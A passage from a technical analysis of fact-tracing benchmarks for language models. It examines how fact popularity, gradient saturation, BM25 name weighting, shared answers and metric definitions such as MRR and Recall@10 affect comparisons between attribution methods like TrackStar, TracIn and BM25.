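The comparison between the two groups of queries also fits an uneven distribution of proponents across queries. The facts learned in pretraining had 2.5 times as many proponents, but BM25 scored 77.6 on both groups, and Random-Target rose only from 14.5 to 15.8, which is within the margin of error. Most of the extra proponents may belong to queries that already had plenty, where a few hundred more barely change the rank of the first proponent. Alternatively, popular facts may also have harder distractors, which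 would cancel the advantage of having more proponents.

### Two meanings of Recall@10

MRR ignores everything after the first hit, so papers often report recall as well. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a comparison of systems that search for evidence about claims, gives the usual definitions. Recall@K is the number of relevant documents in the top K divided by the number of relevant documents that exist. Precision@K is the same number divided by K. For a query with $P$ labelled proponents this means that

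$$\text{Recall@10}=\text{Precision@10}\times\frac{10}{P}$$

If a query has $P$ proponents and $P$ is larger than 10, Recall@10 can't exceed $10/P$, since it counts only the proponents in the top ten results. For a query with 83 proponents, even a perfect ranking has a Recall@10 of only 12%.

Akyürek and colleagues' results on FTRACE-SYNTH, their companion benchmark of invented facts, show how low this ceiling on recall can be. Nearly every document in TracIn's top ten was correct (Precision@10 of 99.50%), but its Recall@10 was 8.02%, which on its own would suggest that the method had failed.

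The number of proponents per fact can also be calculated from these precision and recall scores. Ten results at 99.50% precision contain an average of 9.95 correct documents, and if these are 8.02% of the total, the total is about 124. The scores of the other four methods in the comparison give the same total to within one document. The paper states 62 proponents per fact, but TracIn's recall would then have been 16%. A likely explanation is that each of the 3.19 million training examples expresses two facts. With 50,000 facts, there are about 64 examples per fact if each example counts once, which is close to the stated 62, and about 128 if each counts for both of its facts, which is close to the 124 calculated from the scores.

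On FTRACE-TREX, BM25's Recall@10 was 60.89%. This would be impossible if most queries had 83 separately counted proponents, so it is further evidence that most have far fewer.

Chang and colleagues define Recall@10 differently, as the share of facts for which at least one supporting document appears in the top ten. Its maximum is 100%, and extra supporting documents can raise the score but never lower it. TrackStar scored 0.496 on the T-REx sentences and 0.515 on C4, while BM25 scored 0.773 and 0.845. Both methods scored higher on C4, even though that pool is almost 19 times larger. C4 may contain more passages that support the popular facts, though the two pools also have different kinds of labels.

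Popularity therefore tends to lower the first measure and raise the second. Suppose a fact has 1,000 supporting documents and a method fills its top ten with them. Recall@10 is 1% by the first definition, but the fact counts as a full success by the second. Recall figures from the two papers therefore can't be meaningfully compared, even if the documents and methods are the same.

A larger K raises the maximum possible recall, but that maximum can still be below 1. *DATE-LM* reports Recall@50 on a test that plants false answers for 20 entities in a training set of 5,473 examples. Subtracting the 3,000 irrelevant examples and the half of the remainder that keep their true answers leaves about 62 planted examples per entity. If these are the proponents, Recall@50 can't exceed about 0.81, and the best reported recall, 0.626, is about 77% of that maximum.

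### Counting how often a fact occurs

Correcting for popularity requires an estimate of how many documents support each fact. Pretraining collections are too large for anyone to read in full, so researchers usually count co-mentions, which are documents that mention both the subject and the object. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for several collections, including C4 and Wikipedia. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They identified the mentions with an entity linker, a program that decides which person, place or thing a name refers to. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

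Chang and colleagues used the same idea for the fact frequencies in the TrackStar set, but with plain text matching. A C4 passage counts if it contains some form of both entities' names, ignoring capitalization. Text matching takes less computation, but it can't distinguish two entities with the same name.

A document can mention both entities in a fact without stating the fact. A hotel's web page might mention Florence and a nearby museum about Dante without saying where he was born. Kandpal and colleagues checked one such document by hand for each of 300 trivia questions. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. They describe this as a precision of about 60%, but only the first group would normally count as support in fact tracing. At that rate, a fact with 1,000 co-mentions has about 330 supporting documents. The rate for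 simple triples could well be higher, because trivia questions often combine several conditions. One of their questions describes a building by its architect, city, material and height record, and a page that names only the architect isn't enough to answer it.

Co-mention counts can also be too low. They miss documents where the entity linker misidentifies Dante, even though the text names him, and documents that support a fact indirectly without naming the object. Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with a count of zero because they assumed these were mostly linking errors.

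Despite this noise, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose with the number of co-mentions, from 25% on questions with about ten to over 55% on questions with about 10,000. Counts of the subject alone or the answer alone also correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions with fewer than five co-mentions. Co-mention counts in C4 and Wikipedia have a rank correlation of 0.90, so a fact that is frequent in C4 is likely to be frequent in Wikipedia, and probably has more labelled sentences in T-REx. Fact frequency is therefore a reasonable way to sort queries into rare and common, but a poor substitute for the number of labelled proponents in an exact formula.

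### Possible corrections

The simplest correction is to give every fact the same number of proponents. The *DATE-LM* rerun of the FTRACE data did this, with ten supporting examples per fact. With ten proponents among 6,708 candidates, a random ranking has an MRR of about 0.01, and Recall@50 can reach 1. But 285 facts with ten examples each, plus the 5,000 irrelevant examples that the paper describes, would make 7,850 candidates, not 6,708. Some examples may support more than one fact, or some facts may have fewer than ten.

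Fixing the number of supporting documents per fact also restricts which facts a benchmark can include. The builders have to drop rare facts, which have fewer than ten supporting documents. For a popular fact, they have to keep the surplus documents out of the training set, or else these will count as distractors even though they support the fact. This is feasible in fine-tuning, but in pretraining the builders would have to search the whole collection for those documents.

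Yu and colleagues use Recall@N, where N is the number of documents that support each fact. This solves the ceiling problem because a perfect ranking always scores 1, but luck still affects the score. With 300 distractors, a random ranking has an expected Recall@N of 83/383, or 0.22, for a query with 83 supporting documents, and 0.01 for a query with three. In their experiments, recall also changed much more with N than with the number of facts, so scores at different values of N are not interchangeable.

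A third option is to subtract the part of the score that comes from luck. If $s$ is a method's score on a query and $c$ is the expected score of a random ranking, the corrected score is

$$s'=\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

The corrected score is 0 for a ranking that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Neither Akyürek and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues report corrected scores. The corrected score depends heavily on $c$. With $c=0.42$, the FTRACE-TREX scores of BM25 and TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints would become 0.61 and 0.11. With $c=0.07$, they would become 0.76 and 0.45. Since $c$ varies so much between queries, each query's score has to be corrected before averaging. This can change which of two methods ranks higher, because the correction magnifies differences on queries with many proponents.

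Subtracting luck doesn't remove the other advantage of popular facts, which is that a competent method has more chances to succeed. On the 19.6 million T-REx sentences, $c$ is practically zero, so the correction leaves every score almost unchanged. Researchers could remove this advantage by scoring each proponent as if it were the only one. For each proponent, they would count the distractors ranked above it, add 1 and take the reciprocal, then average the results over the query's proponents. If a query has proponents at ranks 1, 5 and 20, they have 0, 3 and 17 distractors above them and score 1, 1/4 and 1/18. The average is 0.44, whereas the ordinary reciprocal rank is 1. The expected score of a random ranking then depends only on the number of distractors. The calculation needs the full ranked lists but no new training runs. A benchmark that stores only the top ten results for each query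 would have to store the rest.

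## How popularity affects lexical and gradient scores

Popular facts have more correct documents for a method to find. Popularity also changes how easily a method can pick out each document, in different ways for lexical and gradient methods. BM25's lexical scores depend on how rare the names in the query are. Gradient scores depend on how well the model already predicts the fact, and models tend to predict facts better when their training text repeats them.

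### Rare names and BM25

BM25's weight for a query word, $\log\frac{N+1}{N_t}$, grows as the number of documents that contain it, $N_t$, falls. FTRACE-TREX has $N=1{,}560{,}453$ examples, so a name that occurs in five of them and a word that occurs in 50,000 have the weights

$$\log\frac{1{,}560{,}454}{5}\approx 12.7\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log\frac{1{,}560{,}454}{50{,}000}\approx 3.4$$

If a document of average length contains a word once, the rest of the formula multiplies the word's weight by exactly 1, ignoring the constant that every document receives. Suppose a query has this name as its subject and this word as its answer. A document with both scores 16.1, one with only the name scores 12.7, and one with only the answer scores 3.4. Repeating the answer doesn't close the gap, because with $k_1=1.5$, the value that Yu and colleagues used, repetition can multiply a word's weight by at most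 2.5, which raises the answer-only score to at most 8.6.

A rare name nearly identifies its documents. If only five examples contain the name, BM25 ranks them above everything else, and at least one is a labelled proponent, the reciprocal rank is at least 0.2. It will usually be much higher, because most subjects have few facts. A sentence that names an obscure person is therefore quite likely to state the fact in the query. The 552,381 facts in FTRACE-TREX have 310,197 distinct subjects, an average of 1.8 facts per subject, but only 49,166 distinct objects, an average of 11 facts per object.

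A common name narrows the search much less than a rare one. If words were scattered at random across the 1,560,453 examples, a name that occurs in 5 of them and an answer that occurs in 50,000 would appear together in about 0.16 examples, so an example that contains both almost certainly connects them. If the name also occurred in 50,000 examples, the two would appear together by chance in about 1,600. Real names are not scattered at random, and "Paris" and "France" appear together in addresses, match reports and treaties that never mention a capital. BM25 can separate these examples only by the other words of the query, which come from the template. Those words are usually common, and a sentence can state the fact without them. For example, the sentence about Kenneth Leighton's fantasia doesn't contain the word "plays".

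BM25 should therefore do better on facts about obscure subjects, but this is an inference from the formula. Neither Akyürek and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues break down BM25's scores by how rare the subject's name is.

### Labels that reward shared names

The labels in the TrackStar set give BM25 a slight advantage, because a sentence from the right abstract only has to contain both names to count as a proponent, and BM25 ranks such sentences highly.

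An abstract might place a college in the USA in its first sentence and say in its fourth that the college has sent more students abroad than any other in the USA. Both sentences contain both names, so both get a label. If the second sentence says "It has the oldest campus in the country", it gets no label because it contains neither name. A method that ranks the second sentence first loses credit, although that sentence is about as informative as the fourth.

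Chang and colleagues accepted this slight bias to avoid missing many true statements. The bias is limited because a sentence that mentions both names still counts as a distractor if it is outside the abstracts that T-REx links to the fact.

The rule probably adds more labels to popular facts, because famous subjects tend to have longer abstracts, with more sentences that repeat both names. This too is an inference, since Chang and colleagues do not report how many labels the rule added.

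The rule is unlikely to explain most of BM25's lead over TrackStar. On C4, an entailment model assigned the labels, and neither name had to appear. BM25's lead in MRR was larger there (0.349) than on the T-REx sentences (0.227). The embedding model Gecko was slightly ahead of BM25 on T-REx (0.620 to 0.592) and behind it on C4 (0.636 to 0.687), the opposite of what we would expect if the T-REx labels strongly favoured exact word matches. The pools differ in other ways too, and an entailment model may also favour passages that share words with the query, so these comparisons don't rule out a modest effect.

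### Why the gradient of a known fact vanishes

A language model computes a score $z_i$ for every word $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss on the correct word $y$ is $L=-\log p_y$, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss. Its derivatives with respect to the scores are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p_y),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i\quad\text{for every other word } i$$

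The wrong words together have a probability of $1-p_y$. If $r_i$ is word $i$'s share of that remainder, then $p_i=(1-p_y)\,r_i$, and the same factor appears in every component:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=(1-p_y)\cdot(-1),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=(1-p_y)\cdot r_i$$

Yu and colleagues give this derivation and show that, without the factor, the gradient's length always lies between 1 and 1.41. The factor therefore sets the gradient's scale, and the chain rule carries it from the scores to all of the model's parameters. The gradient saturates as the probability of the right word rises. At 50% it has half its full size, and at 99% it has a hundredth.

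At a given checkpoint, the size of the query's gradient does not affect the ranking, because it scales every candidate's score equally, as Chang and colleagues point out for TRAK. The distortion comes from the candidates' gradients. When a model has learned a fact, it also assigns high probability to the answer in the labelled proponents, so their gradients shrink. Documents about less familiar subjects keep large gradients and can outrank them.

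Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about invented functions that each return a fixed value, then tested whether attribution methods could find the documents for a given function. One method, TRAK, multiplies each document's score by the average of $1-p$ over its words, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each word. With one document per function, TRAK ranked the correct document first for 88% of queries.

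Yu and colleagues then added one-line distractors that copy the query's wording but concern other functions. The model had memorised the real documents, so their average $1-p$ was below 0.01. It predicted the distractors less well, and their average was between 0.17 and 0.20. TRAK's success rate fell to 1%. It was 85% when Yu and colleagues removed the $1-p$ factor, which amounts to using gradients of the log-odds instead of the cross-entropy.

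### What normalisation changes

TrackStar and the version of TracIn that Akyürek and colleagues tested both divide each gradient by its length. If a training example has only one word to predict, this division cancels the factor $1-p$ completely. Examples in FTRACE-TREX come close to this case, because the model predicts only the hidden name.

Normalisation removes saturation of a whole web passage but not saturation of one token (a word or piece of a word) within it, because the passage's gradient is a sum over all its tokens. C4 passages have about 440 tokens on average. Suppose 400 of these have gradients of length 0.5 that point in unrelated directions, so their sum has a length of about $\sqrt{400}\times 0.5=10$. Suppose one more token states the queried fact, and its gradient points in the same direction as the query's. If that gradient has length 0.9, it contributes about 0.09 to the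 cosine. If it has length 0.01, it contributes about 0.001, and the passage is nearly indistinguishable from one that never mentions the fact.

Chang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They split their T-REx scores by whether the 8-billion-parameter model answers the query correctly.

| Method | MRR, correct answers | MRR, wrong answers | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product, no corrections | 0.055 | 0.086 | 56% |
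| Gradient product divided by length | 0.258 | 0.286 | 11% |
| TrackStar | 0.358 | 0.379 | 6% |
| Gecko | 0.611 | 0.641 | 5% |
| BM25 | 0.591 | 0.593 | 0.3% |

Without normalisation, facts that the model gets wrong score much better, as saturation predicts. Normalisation removes most of the difference. Chang and colleagues suggest that saturation may explain what remains for TrackStar, but Gecko, which has no access to the model, shows a difference of about the same size. The remaining gap could come from some other difference between the two groups of facts.

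Saturation may also be milder in pretraining than in fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues found average values of $1-p$ between 0.6 and 1.0 for their candidate texts, while the values for Yu and colleagues' memorised documents were below 0.01. A model trained twice on a web collection has not memorised most of the collection's sentences, though it may still predict particular names in them with near certainty.

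Names can also affect gradient scores more directly. When Akyürek and colleagues compared the layers of mT5, TracIn worked best on the embedding layer, which stores one vector for each token. In that layer, an example's gradient is zero for any token the model did not read, so two examples can get a high score only if they share tokens. This may be why most of TracIn's top results for Kenneth Leighton and Mishal Husain share only a name with the query.

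Akyürek and colleagues also divided each gradient component by its typical size, which should give rare tokens more weight, much as BM25's logarithm does. Omitting this step lowered TracIn's MRR by 7.2 points with pretraining checkpoints and by 3.8 points with fine-tuning checkpoints, though the second drop was smaller than the margin of error. TrackStar leaves out the embedding layer, so it can't match names this way.

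### Influence spread over many documents

The influence on a model's prediction of a popular fact may also be spread across more documents. Akyürek and colleagues raise this possibility for FTRACE-TREX, where the signal from each sentence may be weak because mT5 was pretrained on many similar ones.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. A model starts with a probability $p$ of 1% for the right answer and reads five equally good documents in turn, all stating the same fact. Each document raises the log-odds of the answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by three times the current value of $1-p$. The probability rises to 16%, 71%, 85%, 90% and then 92%, and the first two documents account for 94% of the total fall in loss. Those two would get nearly all the credit under a perfect record of training, but all five count as equally correct in a benchmark.

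This alone would not hurt MRR, which needs only one labelled proponent near the top. But TrackStar uses only the final checkpoint, where the model has little left to learn from any of the five. A method does no better if the credit is spread evenly. Raising the probability from 1% to nearly 100% lowers the loss by about 4.6. Divided among 10,000 documents, that is less than 0.0005 each, and chance similarities between unrelated documents can easily be larger.

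The best measurement of popularity's effect comes from Yu and colleagues, who varied the number of documents about each invented function. TRAK retrieved 88% of the right documents when there was one per function and 7% when there were 50. BM25 retrieved all of them in both cases, because each function's name occurs only in its own documents.

However, Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model trained on each document 200 times in the first case and four times in the second. The fall in recall could come from the lighter training on each document as well as from the spread of influence. Recall also didn't fall for every method, and with a plain gradient product it rose from 1% to 11%.

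### Facts learned in fine-tuning and in pretraining

Akyürek and colleagues restrict their main results to facts that mT5 learned in fine-tuning, to avoid saturation. In an appendix, they repeat the test on facts that the model learned during pretraining. The scores below are MRR on a scale of 100. The "representations" method compares the model's internal states and uses no gradients.

| Method | Facts learned in fine-tuning | Facts learned in pretraining |
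|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 62.4 | 54.5 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 48.6 | 64.2 |
| Representations, pretrained model | 60.6 | 50.4 |
| Representations, fine-tuned model | 64.3 | 51.2 |

The facts learned in pretraining had 2.5 times as many labelled proponents on average, so filtering for novel facts also filters by popularity. The filter removes the more popular facts, which mT5 already knew before fine-tuning, and the facts the model still got wrong afterwards.

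Many of the facts it never learned are probably obscure, though Akyürek and colleagues do not report their frequency. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) later searched a modest training text, 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed English, for the 7,731 facts in BEAR. Only 601 had their subject and answer mentioned together more than ten times, and a model trained on the text answered 3.6% of BEAR's questions correctly.

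This filter could push the comparison in either direction. It helps gradient methods by removing facts that the model already knew, but it also helps BM25 by favouring facts whose subjects have rarer names. It lowers every method's score by leaving fewer proponents to find. Scores for the two groups are therefore hard to compare.

Comparisons within a group are safer, because the queries and proponents stay the same and only the checkpoints change. TracIn gets its highest score, 64.2, on facts from pretraining when it uses fine-tuning checkpoints. On the same facts, it scores 54.5 with pretraining checkpoints, which cover the period when the model was still learning. If saturation were the main problem, the fine-tuning checkpoints should give the worst score on these facts, since the model knew them before fine-tuning began. For facts learned in fine-tuning, TracIn does better with checkpoints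 from before the model knew them.

The cancellation described above may be part of the reason. These gradients have unit length and come from examples where the model predicts only a name, so the factor $1-p$ should matter little. That would explain why saturation does not hurt TracIn here, but not why the checkpoints matter so much or why the pattern reverses between the groups.

Saturation can't affect the representation method through gradients. Its score still falls by 10 to 13 points on the more popular facts, even though they have more proponents, so something other than saturation must make those facts harder for it. Sentences about related popular entities may be more similar to one another, which would make them stronger distractors. If so, they could also lower a gradient method's score on popular facts, and a researcher could mistake the result for saturation.

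### TrackStar's retrievals by fact frequency

Only Chang and colleagues directly break down a gradient method's results by fact frequency. They sorted their 5,415 facts into six groups by the number of C4 passages that mention both entities. The lowest group covers facts with 1 to 10 such passages, and the highest covers those with 100,000 to 1,000,000. The top group has 415 facts and the others have 1,000 each. For each fact, they checked whether each of TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages supports the fact, names both entities without supporting it, names one entity, or names neither. They also recorded partial matches, such as a shared first name.

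TrackStar did best on moderately frequent facts. For facts with 100 to 1,000 co-mentions, close to 40% of the retrieved passages supported the fact, and another 40% or so at least partly matched one of the names.

Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), TrackStar's top passage is a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The next is a comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned little about Shumye and that its answer is a guess based on the association between his first name and Ethiopia. Christoph and colleagues (2025), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that models recall some facts for which no training document appears to mention both entities, and attributed this partly to what models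 learn from related facts.

Some of the trend at the rare end is unavoidable. If only four passages in C4 mention both entities in a fact, even a perfect method can fill at most four of the ten places with such passages, and some of those four may not support the fact. The rise from rare to moderate facts therefore does not measure how much better TrackStar gets at recognising support.

Above 10,000 co-mentions, the shares of supporting passages and of passages that name the entities both fell. Availability can't explain these declines, because the collection contains far more of both kinds of passage in this range. Chang and colleagues offer two explanations.

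Noise in the data may affect the results for the highest-frequency groups. Some subjects in T-REx are ordinary words, as in the query "City is located in the following country:", and it is unclear how a model should answer such queries. They would fall in the highest groups because the frequency count uses text matching and "city" occurs in a huge number of passages. Real facts with over 100,000 co-mentions are scarce, so even a few of these queries could visibly affect the results for a group of 415.

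The other explanation is saturation. Chang and colleagues' example is the Munich Symphony Orchestra, whose country of origin is Germany. TrackStar's top passage for this fact is a short recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The model probably learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, so passages that say so would have small gradients at the final checkpoint. But the example doesn't show that saturation is the cause, because the result would look the same if TrackStar simply favoured passages about orchestras.

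The small gap between known and unknown facts on the T-REx sentences is only weak evidence against the saturation account, because those texts are single sentences. In a long C4 passage, hundreds of other tokens can outweigh the one confidently predicted name, and normalisation doesn't prevent this. Saturation could therefore be substantial on C4 even if it is negligible on T-REx.

Both explanations are plausible, but they predict different results for BM25. Subjects such as "City" should also cause trouble for BM25, which gives almost no weight to a word that occurs everywhere. Saturation should not affect BM25. Splitting BM25's C4 results into the same six groups would help to distinguish the explanations, as would removing the ordinary-word subjects by hand from the 1,415 facts in the top two groups. Chang and colleagues report neither test.

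The same split would also show whether BM25's lead over gradient methods grows or shrinks with popularity. The arguments above don't settle this, because both should do worse on popular facts, BM25 because of common names and gradient methods because of saturation and the spread of influence. On FTRACE-TREX, the result depends on the checkpoints. With pretraining checkpoints, BM25's lead over TracIn grows from 15 points on facts learned in fine-tuning to 23 points on the more popular facts learned in pretraining. With fine-tuning checkpoints, it shrinks from 29 points to 13.

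## Shared answers and ambiguous names

A fact can be obscure even when its answer is common. Few documents give the native language of any particular minor actor, but many training examples have the answer "English". A shared answer, which is correct for many queries, can lead a fact-tracing method to documents about the wrong person. Names can also be ambiguous. Several places are called Victoria Park, so a document can contain the right name and still be about the wrong place.

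### How many queries share an answer

The 31,479 queries in FTRACE-TREX have 2,266 distinct objects as answers, an average of about 14 queries per answer. They have 29,464 distinct subjects, so subjects hardly repeat, with an average of 1.07 queries each.

The average of 14 understates the sharing, because a few answers are far more common than the rest. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) measured this in LAMA, the source of the queries. In an average relation, the most common answer covers 22% of the facts, the top three cover 39%, and the top five cover 48%. If each of the 41 relations had 768 queries, the most common answer would be correct for about 169 of them. A query would then share its answer with at least 50 others in the same relation, on average.

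Part of this concentration probably comes from a restriction on LAMA's answers. Petroni and colleagues kept only single-token objects, because predicting several tokens requires extra settings that would obscure what they wanted to measure. The token also had to be in the vocabulary of every model they tested, which left about 21,000 candidates. Usually only frequent words get their own token, so the rule should favour common answers such as "Canada" over the names of small villages, although Petroni and colleagues don't make this claim. The rule also excludes some common two-word answers, such as "New York". The training examples in FTRACE-TREX have no such restriction.

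The selection of queries could make common answers either more or less frequent in the benchmark. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better on objects that appear often in its training text, but not on subjects that do. If mT5 behaves similarly, keeping only the queries it answers correctly after fine-tuning favours common answers, while dropping those it could already answer before fine-tuning favours rarer ones.

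### Why a shared answer produces similar gradients

A model's last layer multiplies a vector $h$, which represents the text it has read, by a matrix with one row for each token. The gradient for this matrix is $(p-e_y)\,h^\top$, where $p-e_y$ is again the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer $y$. For a query $q$ and a training example $z$, the cosine between the two gradients is a product of two cosines:

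$$\cos(q,z)=\cos\left(p_q-e_{y_q},\;p_z-e_{y_z}\right)\times\cos\left(h_q,\;h_z\right)$$

The first factor compares the answers and the second compares the contexts. The first factor is close to 1 if the answers are the same and the model spreads the remaining probability thinly over many words, and it is usually close to 0 if the answers differ. The subject affects the result mainly through the second factor.

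Take the query about the native language of the actor Mammootty, with the answer "Malayalam", and suppose that the contexts have the following similarities:

| Training example | Answers | Contexts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammootty's native language is Malayalam | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Another actor's native language is Malayalam | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mammootty won a film award | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

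The right sentence ranks first, but the sentence about the other actor scores nearly as high. If unusual wording lowered the right sentence's context similarity to 0.6, the sentence about the other actor would rank above it. BM25 would normally rank the sentence about the film award above the one about the other actor, because "Mammootty" is a rarer word than "Malayalam".

Training on the other actor's sentence also affects the query, because it moves the matrix row for "Malayalam" towards that sentence's context vector. Prompts whose answer is a language probably have similar context vectors, so the step raises the score of "Malayalam" for all of them. This strengthens the model's general tendency to give that answer, which researchers call the answer's prior.

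This calculation covers only the last layer. The gradients of earlier layers may carry more information about the subject, and Akyürek and colleagues got their best TracIn results with the embedding layer.

### What TrackStar retrieves

Chang and colleagues found that 62% of the C4 passages in TrackStar's top ten match at least part of the correct answer. They suggest that such passages may contribute to the answer's prior. The figure also includes passages that do support the fact. One word is enough for a match, so "States" can count for "United States", and many web passages are long enough to contain such words by chance. Chang and colleagues don't give the same percentage for BM25 or for randomly chosen passages, so it is hard to tell how much of the 62% is due to the gradients.

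Their clearest example of answer matching is the query "Présent is in the following language:". The right answer is French, but the model answered "English". One of the top three passages for that answer is an unrelated web page that repeats the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English", with some variations in the languages listed. Because a passage's gradient is a sum over all its tokens, Chang and colleagues suspect that many weakly relevant repetitions can add up to a high score. This example comes from a separate analysis of wrong answers, so it isn't part of the 62%, which they measured on correct answers.

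Shared names may matter as much as shared answers. Chang and colleagues print the top passage for ten randomly chosen queries. Nine of the ten contain at least one word of the subject's name, but only two visibly contain the answer. For "Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in the city of:", with the answer "Paris", the top passage is about a different man, Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec. The one passage without the subject's name matches the wording of the relation. For "Disneyland is named after:", it explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. Ten passages are too few for firm conclusions, especially since some are truncated in the paper.

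### The controls in FTRACE-TREX

FTRACE-TREX controls for answer matching with 100 same-answer distractors on each query's shortlist and a Random-Target baseline. Without the distractors, a method could often find the labelled proponents just by matching the answer. For the query "Mishal Husain works for ___" (BBC), the method that compares internal representations ranked one of these distractors second, a sentence about the BBC sitcom *The Vicar of Dibley*.

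Some answers are too rare to supply 100 distractors. Many-to-one relations usually supply enough, since thousands of people share a native language, for example. One-to-one relations may not, but distractors can come from any relation, so the answer's frequency matters more than the relation. The query about which country Paris is the capital of has one labelled fact, but plenty of other examples have the answer "France". A query about the capital of a remote province may have very few distractors. If half of the 1,560,453 training examples hide an object, each distinct object has an average of only about 16 examples.

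A shortage of same-answer distractors makes answer matching look better than it is. Suppose a query has five labelled sentences and a method ranks all candidates with the right answer above the rest, in random order. Its expected MRR is 0.16 with 100 same-answer distractors, 0.41 with 20 and 1 with none. Akyürek and colleagues don't report how many queries had fewer than 100 of these distractors.

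TracIn's lead over Random-Target shows that it uses more than the answer. Akyürek and colleagues report MRR scores, on a scale of 100, for matching only one part of the triple, and we need these to work out how much more it uses. The column headed "Subject" probably counts shared objects, so at least one other heading is probably wrong too.

Random-Target's scores all make sense if "Predicate" actually holds the scores for subjects, "Subject" those for objects, and "Object" those for relations. Swapping only "Subject" and "Object" would leave two implausible scores. Random-Target would score 63.56 for matching subjects, which is far too high because an example with the right answer and the right subject is nearly always a labelled proponent. It would also score 14.71 for matching relations, which is too low because examples with the same answer often share a relation. This reading is an inference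 from the numbers, but it also explains why every method's "Predicate" score is close to its score for the whole triple. The table uses the corrected headings.

| Method | Same object | Same relation | Same subject | Whole triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-Target | 98.1 | 63.6 | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| BM25 | 88.3 | 85.7 | 79.3 | 77.6 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 86.5 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
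| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 99.5 | 88.7 | 49.2 | 48.6 |
| Representations, pretrained model | 81.8 | 74.0 | 63.0 | 60.6 |
| Representations, fine-tuned model | 94.1 | 80.5 | 66.3 | 64.3 |

If this reading is right, shared answers account for most of the errors that TracIn makes with fine-tuning checkpoints. A query's reciprocal rank is at most 0.5 when its top result has the wrong object, so a score of 99.5 out of 100 means that the top result has the right object for at least 99% of queries. But a labelled proponent can be first for at most 48.6% of them. For at least half of the queries, the top result therefore has the right object but is about something else. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only about 11% with pretraining checkpoints.

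FTRACE-TREX has no matching baseline for subjects. Such a baseline would give the same high score to every example that mentions the query's subject, and it would probably do very well, because the average subject has only 1.8 facts in the training examples. Comparing it with BM25 would show how much of BM25's score comes from finding the name alone.

### Guessing from names and prompts

A model can also get an answer right without having learned the fact. The best-known studies of this, from 2019 to 2022, tested BERT and similar models, so their percentages are out of date. But they used LAMA's facts, and their methods would work on newer models.

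Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, noticed that BERT often guesses from how a name sounds. It correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To measure the effect, they removed the LAMA questions with helpful names in two steps:

- They removed every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___" (Fiat). This took out 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
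- For seven sets of questions about people's birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages, they asked BERT where each part of the person's name is common. If the right answer was in its top three guesses, they removed the question. This took out 58% of the questions about native languages.

BERT-base's accuracy fell from 29.2% on all questions to 22.3% after the first step and 20.2% after the second. This drop is unlikely to be mainly due to the remaining questions being harder, because when Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with an entity vector learned from Wikipedia, the model's accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

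Questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, as "Fiat" is part of "Fiat Multipla", also affect fact-tracing labels. In the TrackStar set, a sentence from the right abstract counts as a proponent if it contains the names of both the subject and the answer, so for these facts the subject's name is enough. Counting passages that mention both entities likewise amounts to counting passages that mention the subject, which makes the fact look more frequent than it is. Chang and colleagues don't report how many of their facts are like this.

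Models can guess from the prompt as well. Cao and colleagues built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as LAMA but makes every answer equally common within its relation. BERT-large scored 30.36% on LAMA and 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. Some of the drop may be due to more obscure facts, because WIKI-UNI gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. But BERT's predictions barely adapted to the even distribution of answers. Its five most frequent predictions in each relation made up 52% of its predictions on WIKI-UNI, although the five most common answers were correct for only 8% of the questions.

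They also hid the subject, leaving prompts such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, predictions made without a subject correlated above 0.6 with predictions for the full prompts. Wording that suits the common answers can therefore raise accuracy even if it describes the wrong relation. For the relation "work location", accuracy was 11% with the prompt "used to work in" and 40% with "was born in".

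In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tested whether the training text causes such guesses. For each phrasing of a relation, they found which objects appear with it most often in Wikipedia and a collection of books. They then compared how often a model predicts the most common object with how often it predicts the next most common one, for the same subject and phrasing. The effect would be 100 points for a model that always gave the most common object and 0 for one that was always right.

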